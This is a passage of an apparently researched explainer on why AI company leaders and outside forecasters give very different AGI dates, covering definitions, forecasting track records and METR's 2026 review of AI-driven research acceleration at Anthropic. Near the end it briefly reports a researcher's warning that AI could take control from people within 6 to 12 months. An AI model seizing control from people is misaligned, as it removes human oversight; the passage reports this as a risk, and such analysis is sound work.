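| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Yes | Cheaper than people | No | Better than human workers | No |
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Must operate robots, but needs no body | No | No | Nobel level in most relevant fields | No |
| AGI (OpenAI) | Unclear | No | No | No | No |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | No | No | Public announcement | No | No |
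| General AI (Metaculus) | Yes | No | Public announcement | No | No |
| AGI (LEAP) | No | At most five times human labour | On sale | Better than the 90th percentile of professionals | Yes |
| SAR | No | Not stated | No | In AI research only | No |
| TED-AI | No | No | No | Yes | No |

OpenAI's entry for robotics is unclear because its definition refers to "most economically valuable work". Sarma and colleagues point out that this doesn't specify which tasks count or how many make up "most". OpenAI may need good robots to reach AGI if manual work counts, but software alone could qualify if it doesn't.

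The harder Metaculus question is much more specific. Its criteria, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies for a play-money market, include a two-hour conversation in which judges trying to expose the machine can send it text, images and audio. Sarma and colleagues think such precision makes forecasts earlier, because a website needs tests that someone can check, which narrows what is being forecast. The car-assembly test makes them later, so the net effect on Metaculus's date isn't obvious.

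Powerful AI and TED-AI are the closest match in the table. In February 2026, Amodei's 50% date for powerful AI was between early 2028 and early 2029. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was around mid-2029. If definitions explained the gap, we would expect a leader and an outsider forecasting almost the same event to give almost the same date, as these two did. But Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI and was forecasting early dates long before this, so he is not representative of outsiders in general.

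The leaders with the earliest dates don't all have the easiest targets, either. Shane Legg's 2028 date is for "minimal AGI", but Amodei and Musk give similar dates for much more demanding milestones.

### Lining up Amodei's date with LEAP's

Amodei's 50% date for powerful AI is about mid-2028, if we take the middle of his range. The median LEAP expert's forecast implies a date of about 2057 for AGI, after allowing for the chance that it doesn't arrive this century. To compare the two, we can start with Amodei's date and estimate how much later the same technology would meet the conditions in the Forecasting Research Institute's question.

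Four of those conditions are extra. One is easier, because LEAP's AGI has to beat a very good professional and Amodei's has to beat a Nobel laureate. Nobody has measured how many years each condition adds, so **every figure in this table is a guess**:

| Difference in LEAP's question | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers every mainly non-physical occupation | 0 | +1 | +3 |
| Costs at most five times as much as human labour | 0 | +1 | +2 |
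| Is commercially available | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| More than half of LEAP's panelists agree that AGI exists | +1 | +2 | +5 |
| Has to beat a very good professional, not a Nobel laureate | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| **Total years** | **−1** | **+4** | **+12** |

The first condition could matter because AI is better at some tasks than others. It might make discoveries in biology while still struggling in an office job where nobody writes down how things work. But powerful AI can, by definition, do anything a person can do through a computer, so it shouldn't struggle with that job for long.

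Cost probably adds little. Redwood Research found that AI agents cost about 3% as much as people even as their tasks got longer, though the first powerful AI may be much more expensive to run. Commercial release could take longer if a government blocks it or if the company keeps its best model for its own research.

Agreement is the hardest to guess. Company leaders already disagree about whether AGI has arrived, and LEAP's panel includes people who expect institutions to change slowly. But only half the panelists need to be convinced, and by then they could try the system themselves.

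The low guess widens the gap slightly. The middle guess moves Amodei's date to mid-2032 and leaves a gap of about 25 years. The high guess moves it to mid-2040 and leaves a gap of about 17 years. The high guess probably exaggerates the effect of the definition, because the delays would overlap. For example, prices can fall while panelists are still debating.

The two forecasts also differ in confidence. Amodei gave at least a 90% chance of powerful AI within ten years, or by early 2036. Adding the full 12 years turns this into at least a 90% chance of LEAP's AGI by early 2048, while the median expert's figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050.

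The definition could explain the whole gap only if the technology existed for almost three decades before it met LEAP's conditions. Delays can last that long. Sarma and colleagues note that American manufacturing became more productive only two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. But LEAP's question is about a product and a vote, neither of which requires the economy to change first. Software also spreads faster than electric motors, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

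This calculation covers only the logical differences between the two milestones. The AI Impacts experiments show that wording can also affect people's answers in ways that logic doesn't justify, and this could have shifted LEAP's results in both directions. LEAP's question refers to occupations, the word that went with much later dates in the AI Impacts survey, but LEAP also asked panelists for a year, the format that produced earlier dates. Nobody has published a proper test, which would give some of LEAP's panelists Amodei's definition and ask Amodei LEAP's question.

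Definitions matter much more when the dates are close. In July 2026 the Metaculus median for general AI was just over two years after Amodei's date, and Metaculus's robotics requirement could easily account for that difference. Definitions explain even less of the gap between Hassabis and LEAP than of the gap between Amodei and LEAP, because Hassabis gave a 50% chance by the end of 2030 for a standard that is harder than LEAP's in most respects.

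### Same question, different answers

If definitions were the whole story, people who answered identical questions would mostly agree. They often differ by years.

In LEAP's eighth survey, for example, panelists predicted the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, then eight months away. The medians were close, at 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. But the same panelists' median dates for eight-hour tasks were as much as nine years apart, from 2028 for superforecasters to 2037 for the public.

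Something similar happened in a survey of forecasts for AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* divided the respondents into those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later. The two groups predicted the year's test scores about equally well. They disagreed about what would happen later, particularly whether higher scores would lead to AI with much larger effects. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that it is several decades away.

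Experts can also disagree about a single, fairly concrete achievement. LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, though both groups had read the same definition.

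Forecasters who use the same terms and follow the same news still disagree. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz, using the same term and considering the same evidence, put the chance somewhat below 50%, a small difference that the definition doesn't explain.

None of these comparisons includes company leaders. The closest evidence comes from LEAP's early surveys, in which many questions didn't mention AGI. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the level in 2025. Murphy and colleagues concluded that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts "fall far short" of what company leaders were warning about. Those leaders hadn't forecast working hours, and powerful AI could exist for a while before many people used it. Still, the panel was cautious even on questions that didn't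 depend on a strict definition of AGI.

### Do leaders gain from loose terms?

A leader's forecast for AGI is hard to prove wrong if the leader never defines the term. Altman forecast that AGI would arrive before 2029, and he has also suggested that it has already gone by. If it has, his forecast came true early, and if it hasn't, he has two more years. OpenAI's president announced the AGI era at a company product launch, where a vague but impressive term was particularly useful.

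Definitions are also vague outside the companies. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* finds that authors use "transformative" for anything from effects AI already has on some industries to a change on the scale of the agricultural revolution. One person could say transformative AI is here and another that it is 30 years away, and both could be right by their own definitions.

Leaders could use more precise definitions. The one based on a well-educated adult produces a score, which Sarma and colleagues report as 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. A leader could forecast when a model would score 100%. But many would reasonably object that a model could score 100% and still be unable to run a project, so a leader who refuses to adopt a particular test isn't necessarily acting in bad faith.

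Amodei's and Hassabis's forecasts are the main evidence that the early dates don't come from loose terms. Both men have described what they are forecasting in some detail and chosen demanding standards, which makes it easier for critics to show that they were wrong. They still expect AI to meet those standards decades before LEAP's experts expect AGI. Loose terms do make Altman's forecasts harder to check.

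Governments have a practical reason to ask AI company leaders how they define AGI. In RAND's 2024 exercises simulating a crisis over AGI, participants recommended dramatically different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

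## How earlier predictions turned out

Different definitions can't explain a gap of almost 30 years, so either Amodei or LEAP's median expert is probably badly wrong about AI itself. Nobody can check their AGI dates yet, but many shorter-term forecasts have come due since 2022. In most of them, outsiders expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Company leaders expected it to improve slightly faster than it did, though they do much worse on one public scorecard.

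### What the 2022 tournament missed

The XPT, the 2022 tournament for superforecasters and experts, had 172 questions. By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of them, which covered AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

Superforecasters did about as well as experts answering questions in their own fields. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. A typical member of a comparison group of educated people would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

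On AI, both groups were too pessimistic, and superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability that each group put on what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
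| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four mistakes are not independent, because large language models produced all four results. Anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to be wrong about all four.

Experts may have predicted AI progress better than superforecasters because they are optimistic about the technology they work on, rather than because they have better judgement. Such optimism improves their scores when the technology does well. Experts also expected more of green technology than superforecasters did, and those forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

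Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions suited these rules because they were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the rule that extends the trend. This is mildly encouraging for Amodei, who mostly extends a trend, although the trends in the tournament only had to hold for about three years.

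Sarma and colleagues describe a similar result in a smaller contest, in which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. At first, AI experts and superforecasters both guessed far too low. By the second year the AI experts had adjusted, but the superforecasters' guesses were still too low.

### Too slow for another 18 months

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd reviewed more recent forecasts and found that experts had again underestimated the pace of progress, and superforecasters had underestimated it even more. He judged company leaders slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took between six and 18 months.

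Todd has a stake in this, since critics had accused him of falling for executives' hype when he argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. But he marks himself down too, and anyone can check the figures:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
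| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work that AI assists with | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd made his FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts as a member of the LEAP panel. Both were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panelist was even further off.

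LEAP's time-horizon forecasts seem to extend an old trend. The Forecasting Research Institute gave 1.5 hours as the record on 20 April 2026. If that figure doubled every seven months, the rate in the International AI Safety Report, it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of December, which matches the median expert's answer. If it doubled every 4.6 months, the UN panel's faster rate, it would reach about 5.3 hours, compared with Todd's forecast of six.

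He made a related mistake in his earlier forecasts. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, which was too low because the fast trend continued. He also misjudged how test scores grow. When a score is low, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so expecting the same few points of growth each year leads to guesses that are too low.

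Even people who specialise in measuring AI have had this problem. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the length of software task that AI would complete about half the time by the end of the year. The record was about five hours, and Cotra's median was 24. A new model then reached about 12 hours within weeks. By 5 March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered the forecast much too conservative. (The 12 hours was a rough estimate, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours.)

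Cotra had come third among the 421 people who forecast 2025's progress in a survey that Epoch AI analysed. That group did well on test scores:

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
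| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The 421 forecasters easily outdid LEAP on FrontierMath, where most LEAP members expected a score below 32% even a year later. Most of the 421 came from X and a newsletter, and those with AI experience had mainly worked in the field for five years or less. Half of the 421 expected HLMI by 2030. Inside information probably doesn't explain their success, so forecasters evidently didn't need a company leader's access to predict AI progress in 2025, though it helped to expect the recent pace to continue.

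The survey respondents' revenue forecasts were much too low, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI calculates that correcting that figure would have raised a fairly optimistic forecast only to about $19 billion.

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had one. The people who expected slow change were therefore right about the outcome closest to transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense.

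### A maths breakthrough expected in 2054

The largest forecasting error Todd's review describes is in mathematics. In its December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

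A researcher whose median forecast was 2054 would have given about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026 if they thought the chance was the same every year. They would have given a lower figure if they thought the chance would rise as AI improved.

Todd did little better, giving the breakthrough a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected new ideas to be much harder for AI than difficult problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

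This should make us trust researchers' later dates less, particularly for intellectual work. We can't infer from it how much earlier HLMI will arrive, because that depends on the last task machines learn to do. Solving a famous maths problem turned out to be one of the easier tasks for AI, and something else will be harder.

### One hit in five

Executives look far worse in the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). This website tracks what it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI". On 4 September 2026 it listed 11, of which five had a verdict:

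| Prediction | Forecaster | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning outperforms radiologists by 2021 | Geoffrey Hinton | Missed |
| AI wins gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Hit |
| AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Musk | Missed |
| AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Altman | Missed |
| AI writes 90% of code in 2025 | Amodei | Missed |

Company leaders made three of the four predictions that missed and none that came true. With only five predictions in total, though, reclassifying one miss as a success would double the success rate from 20% to 40%.

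The scorecard's results also depend on which predictions it includes. Highly publicized predictions tend to be bold, and bold predictions fail more often. The scorecard doesn't include OpenAI's goal of an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI announced on 6 September, two days after the scorecard's date, that it had reached this goal, though this was the company's own assessment.

A claim that something will happen by a certain year can be wrong only by being too early, so a list of bold claims leaves out forecasts that were too slow. It omits the 2.3% chance that superforecasters gave olympiad gold, which was a worse forecast than Yudkowsky's. Todd compares numbers with numbers, so his method catches errors in both directions. Executives can therefore look unreliable on the list and better than most in Todd's comparison, even when the two agree on every fact.

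Strict deadlines add to the contrast because a prediction that comes true a month late counts as a miss, just like one that never comes true. The roundup *2025 in AI predictions* likewise marks as false a forecast that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of knowledge, by the end of 2025. The best score was 37.2%, but a score of 74% would also have been marked false. Todd asks how long the delay was, which is more useful for working out when AGI will arrive.

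Scoring a prediction also requires deciding what it meant. In 2016 Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that the technology would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training radiologists. The Ledger tests whether demand for human radiologists fell. It didn't, since their number in the US grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That is a good reason to call Hinton's advice wrong, but it doesn't show whether software reads scans better than people do. The problem with counting Yudkowsky's prediction as a hit is that it was one side of a bet, and people can sensibly bet on something they think is unlikely if the odds are good enough.

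### What "90% of code" could mean

The judgment that Amodei's prediction missed depends mostly on how its wording is read. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in 12 months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He didn't say whose code he meant. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025) considered only Anthropic's code, a reading that favors Amodei. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) includes later figures from inside and outside the company.

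| What counts as code | Share written by AI |
|---|---|
| Code that some Anthropic teams add to shared projects | About 90% in October 2025 |
| Anything useful at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Probably closer to 90% than 50% in October 2025 |
| Code that Anthropic as a whole adds to shared projects | About 50% in October 2025 |
| Anthropic's code, according to a spokesperson | 70–90% in January 2026 |
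| Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub, US only | About 29%, in a study from January 2026 |

In an interview in the autumn of 2025, Amodei called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held on many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research disagreed, estimating that a reasonable version of the prediction would take 9 to 15 months to come true rather than his three to six. The prediction was much further off for the software industry as a whole.

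In March 2026, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) conceded that Amodei was wrong only in being "too facile". The blog had saved his prediction a year earlier, intending to laugh at it.

So the Ledger's record of a miss is compatible with Todd's view that leaders' predictions are a little early. Nine to 15 months is 1.5 to 2.5 times Amodei's six-month deadline, which is within the range Todd suggests.

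Redwood Research also doubted that the share of code written by AI meant much, because AI can easily produce a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before. This raises its share without getting much more done. Redwood Research guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive. So even if Amodei's percentage was exactly right, it would be little help in predicting when AI will replace engineers.

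### Stretching a two-year claim

If something an executive forecasts to be six months away actually takes six to 18 months, the wait is one to three times as long as forecast. At that ratio, something forecast to be two years away would take two to six years.

| Claim | Made | Stated wait | Wait multiplied by one to three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: powerful AI by early 2027 | March 2025 | Up to 2 years | March 2027 to March 2031 |
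| Amodei: even odds of powerful AI in 1–3 years | February 2026 | 2 years, the middle of his range | February 2028 to February 2032 |
| Musk: AI smarter than any one human | April 2024 | 20 months | End of 2025 to April 2029 |

The claim that Redwood Research quotes from Anthropic's advice to the White House would become a range ending near the Metaculus median of late 2030. The latest date for Amodei's claim is still about 25 years earlier than the date LEAP's experts imply. For LEAP's date to be right, executives would have to be far more wrong about AGI than they have been in their predictions about the next six months.

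However, multiplying may be the wrong correction. Todd's rule is based on predictions about the near future, and we can't tell from those whether leaders underestimate the wait by a multiple or by a fixed amount. If the error is a fixed delay of up to a year, Anthropic's prediction would extend only to March 2028.

The forecasts in *AI 2027* offer a check over a longer period. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. At those speeds, two years of predicted progress take 3.1 or 2.7 years. Todd puts the pace at 70–90%, which gives 2.2 to 2.9 years. *AI 2027* wasn't written by executives, but it predicted similarly fast progress, and its delays are towards the shorter end of Todd's range.

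Even this kind of grading involves judgement. Lifland and Kokotajlo's original graph contained an error, so they found that time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of the trajectory they had intended but only 0.66 times the pace of the one they had published. The scenario also overestimated bug-fixing scores, predicting 85% by mid-2025, when the best model got 74.5%. It underestimated revenue: it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, according to Todd, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

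Multiplying the wait by three also assumes that the predicted event eventually happens, so it won't help with predictions that are wrong rather than late. Musk's claim is already listed as a miss in the Ledger, but under this rule nobody could reject it until April 2029.

### From tests to transformative AI

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress on things that are easy to measure, and AI may be improving faster on those than on other work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from test scores with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. For 1 September 2026, the test scores implied that the best AI could do 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work and 177 times Google's, which puts those figures at about 12 and 9 minutes. Comparing the same models reduces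 the ratios to 33 and 41.

AI looks particularly weak by the 80% standard. In November 2026, OpenAI published data on its researchers' use of coding agents. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. To succeed 80% of the time, they have to stick to tasks of a few minutes. They also failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of a trained model.

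Naam discusses the objection that real work may include tasks that nobody could do as described. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. That could account for some of the difference between performance on tests and at work, but a 26.7-hour time horizon still doesn't mean that a company can safely hand over a job of that length.

METR has the same concern about its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in November and warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored them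 found none useful. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Both results are consistent with Hassabis and Amodei's worry that AI may struggle with work that is hard to check.

The time-horizon trend is also less regular than it looks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasts that extend the trend from the years when AI was progressing through the 2-to-30-minute range may predict too much progress. But AI has kept improving quickly since it passed 30 minutes, so this doesn't account for the recent gains.

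Even perfect short-range forecasts might not show who is right about AGI. In the 2025 survey, people with early and late dates for HLMI made about equally accurate short-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found something similar for views on risk, rather than AGI dates. In its tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no relation to their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

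More of the tournament's questions have 2030 deadlines. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

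## What outsiders found when given inside access

Track records can't show whether company leaders know something outsiders don't. In 2026 Anthropic allowed a more direct test of this by opening its internal data to METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons. METR found faster progress inside the company than outsiders had expected, and outsiders who trusted METR moved their dates towards Amodei's. Both would be expected if private information explains the gap between leaders' and outsiders' dates. But the forecasters whose old and new dates can be compared moved by about one to three years, while LEAP's experts are 29 years away from Amodei.

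### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and AI usage. The scores covered some unreleased models. METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

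*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked that member's work. METR also admitted that it could lose access in future if it criticised Anthropic.

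In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no".

The main weakness of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that outsiders can check little of it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR could say when this affected its findings. METR writes in the opening note that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers speed up.

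Even people who saw the redacted evidence disagreed about what it meant. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Publishing all of it might therefore have created more disagreement than it resolved.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check halfway through, on how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, and METR did not verify the split. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the company wants the public to track.

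### About twice the earlier pace

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, and 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
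| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

A pace 1.9 times the old one brings nearly two years' worth of progress in a year, while a pace 1.1 times the old one is barely faster than before. The 95% interval describes the uncertainty within one method of analysis, so it doesn't cover the lowest result, which came from a different method.

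METR gives two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change since then. Or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its rivals do, in which case its own trend could be the better guide.

METR then guessed that "perhaps" 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Most of its reasoning for the 80% figure is redacted. METR also found that models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, so the figure doesn't mean that AI was working alone. Researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that models might soon be able to make such contributions without people.

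In September, METR (2026) reached a similar conclusion from a narrower test of an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, for which it had much less internal information. It found that the model was substantially better than Anthropic's previous model at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

### What Anthropic had kept to itself

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR read a private version of the report, which stated this with less certainty. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private report's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's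 indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company crosses it when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its IPO filing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that models from as early as 15 July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

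Anthropic did have private information, and it indicated slightly faster progress than the public statement suggested. If the company had been exaggerating the speed of its internal progress, METR should have found that progress was slower than the statement suggested.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the scores of unreleased models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The scores of public models alone leave that possibility open. But including the unreleased models raised the estimated pace only slightly, from about 1.7 times the old rate, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9 times.

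A forum user redrew METR's graph in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026). Two of the unreleased models scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress at 29 points a year. The data also fitted fairly well with a one-off jump at Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. That would still be an acceleration, but part of last year's gain wouldn't be repeated.

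### Ten times the labour

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of AI researchers. Cotra works through the steps:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better software. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to do all the accelerating. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total to four units means software must now contribute three, so it has to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
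2. Better software takes researchers and experiments. If both matter equally and the supply of experiments doesn't accelerate, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of the speed-up in software, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough figure for today is ten times.

Making someone ten times faster adds more than giving them nine colleagues, because colleagues have to coordinate. Cotra compares the speedup to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

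In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, the speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported from the latest model had reached 12 times by October. Cotra thinks this matches the calculation surprisingly well. But if the polls are badly inflated, either METR's estimate is too high or something besides AI contributed more.

### Who changed their forecasts

The AI Futures Project published new forecasts five days after METR's study. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo had given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029, the earliest forecast in the group. Now all the forecasters expected one in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. Lifland and colleagues name METR's study as the biggest single reason.

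They calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then estimated the arrival of an SAR in several ways:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
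| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the futures that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The full model gives the earliest date because it lets each generation of AI speed up the next. It gives a later date if AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May, since the speed-up would then have grown more slowly. The methods are not independent checks, as most rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's reading of it. Lifland and colleagues wrote the update in a hurry and warned that it might contain modelling errors, though they doubted any would change the main conclusions.

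All this depends heavily on METR's central estimate. METR would not be surprised if the true pace were 1.3 times the old one. At that pace, if AI again accounted for 80% of the increase, it would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected for this year.

*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) covered a wave of revisions in which Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz reports that Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who had doubted Amodei's optimism in February, now expects superintelligence by 2030. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI could take control from people within 6 to 12 months, but he was describing a risk rather than giving a median date. Mowshowitz moved his own date slightly earlier and would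 be surprised if nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028.

These people were reacting to the same study, and several of them talk to one another. Greenblatt helped with Cotra's modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on the draft. Their agreement is therefore not much stronger as evidence than METR's study by itself.

### Experiments need computers too

The economist Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed position within weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in compute for experiments.

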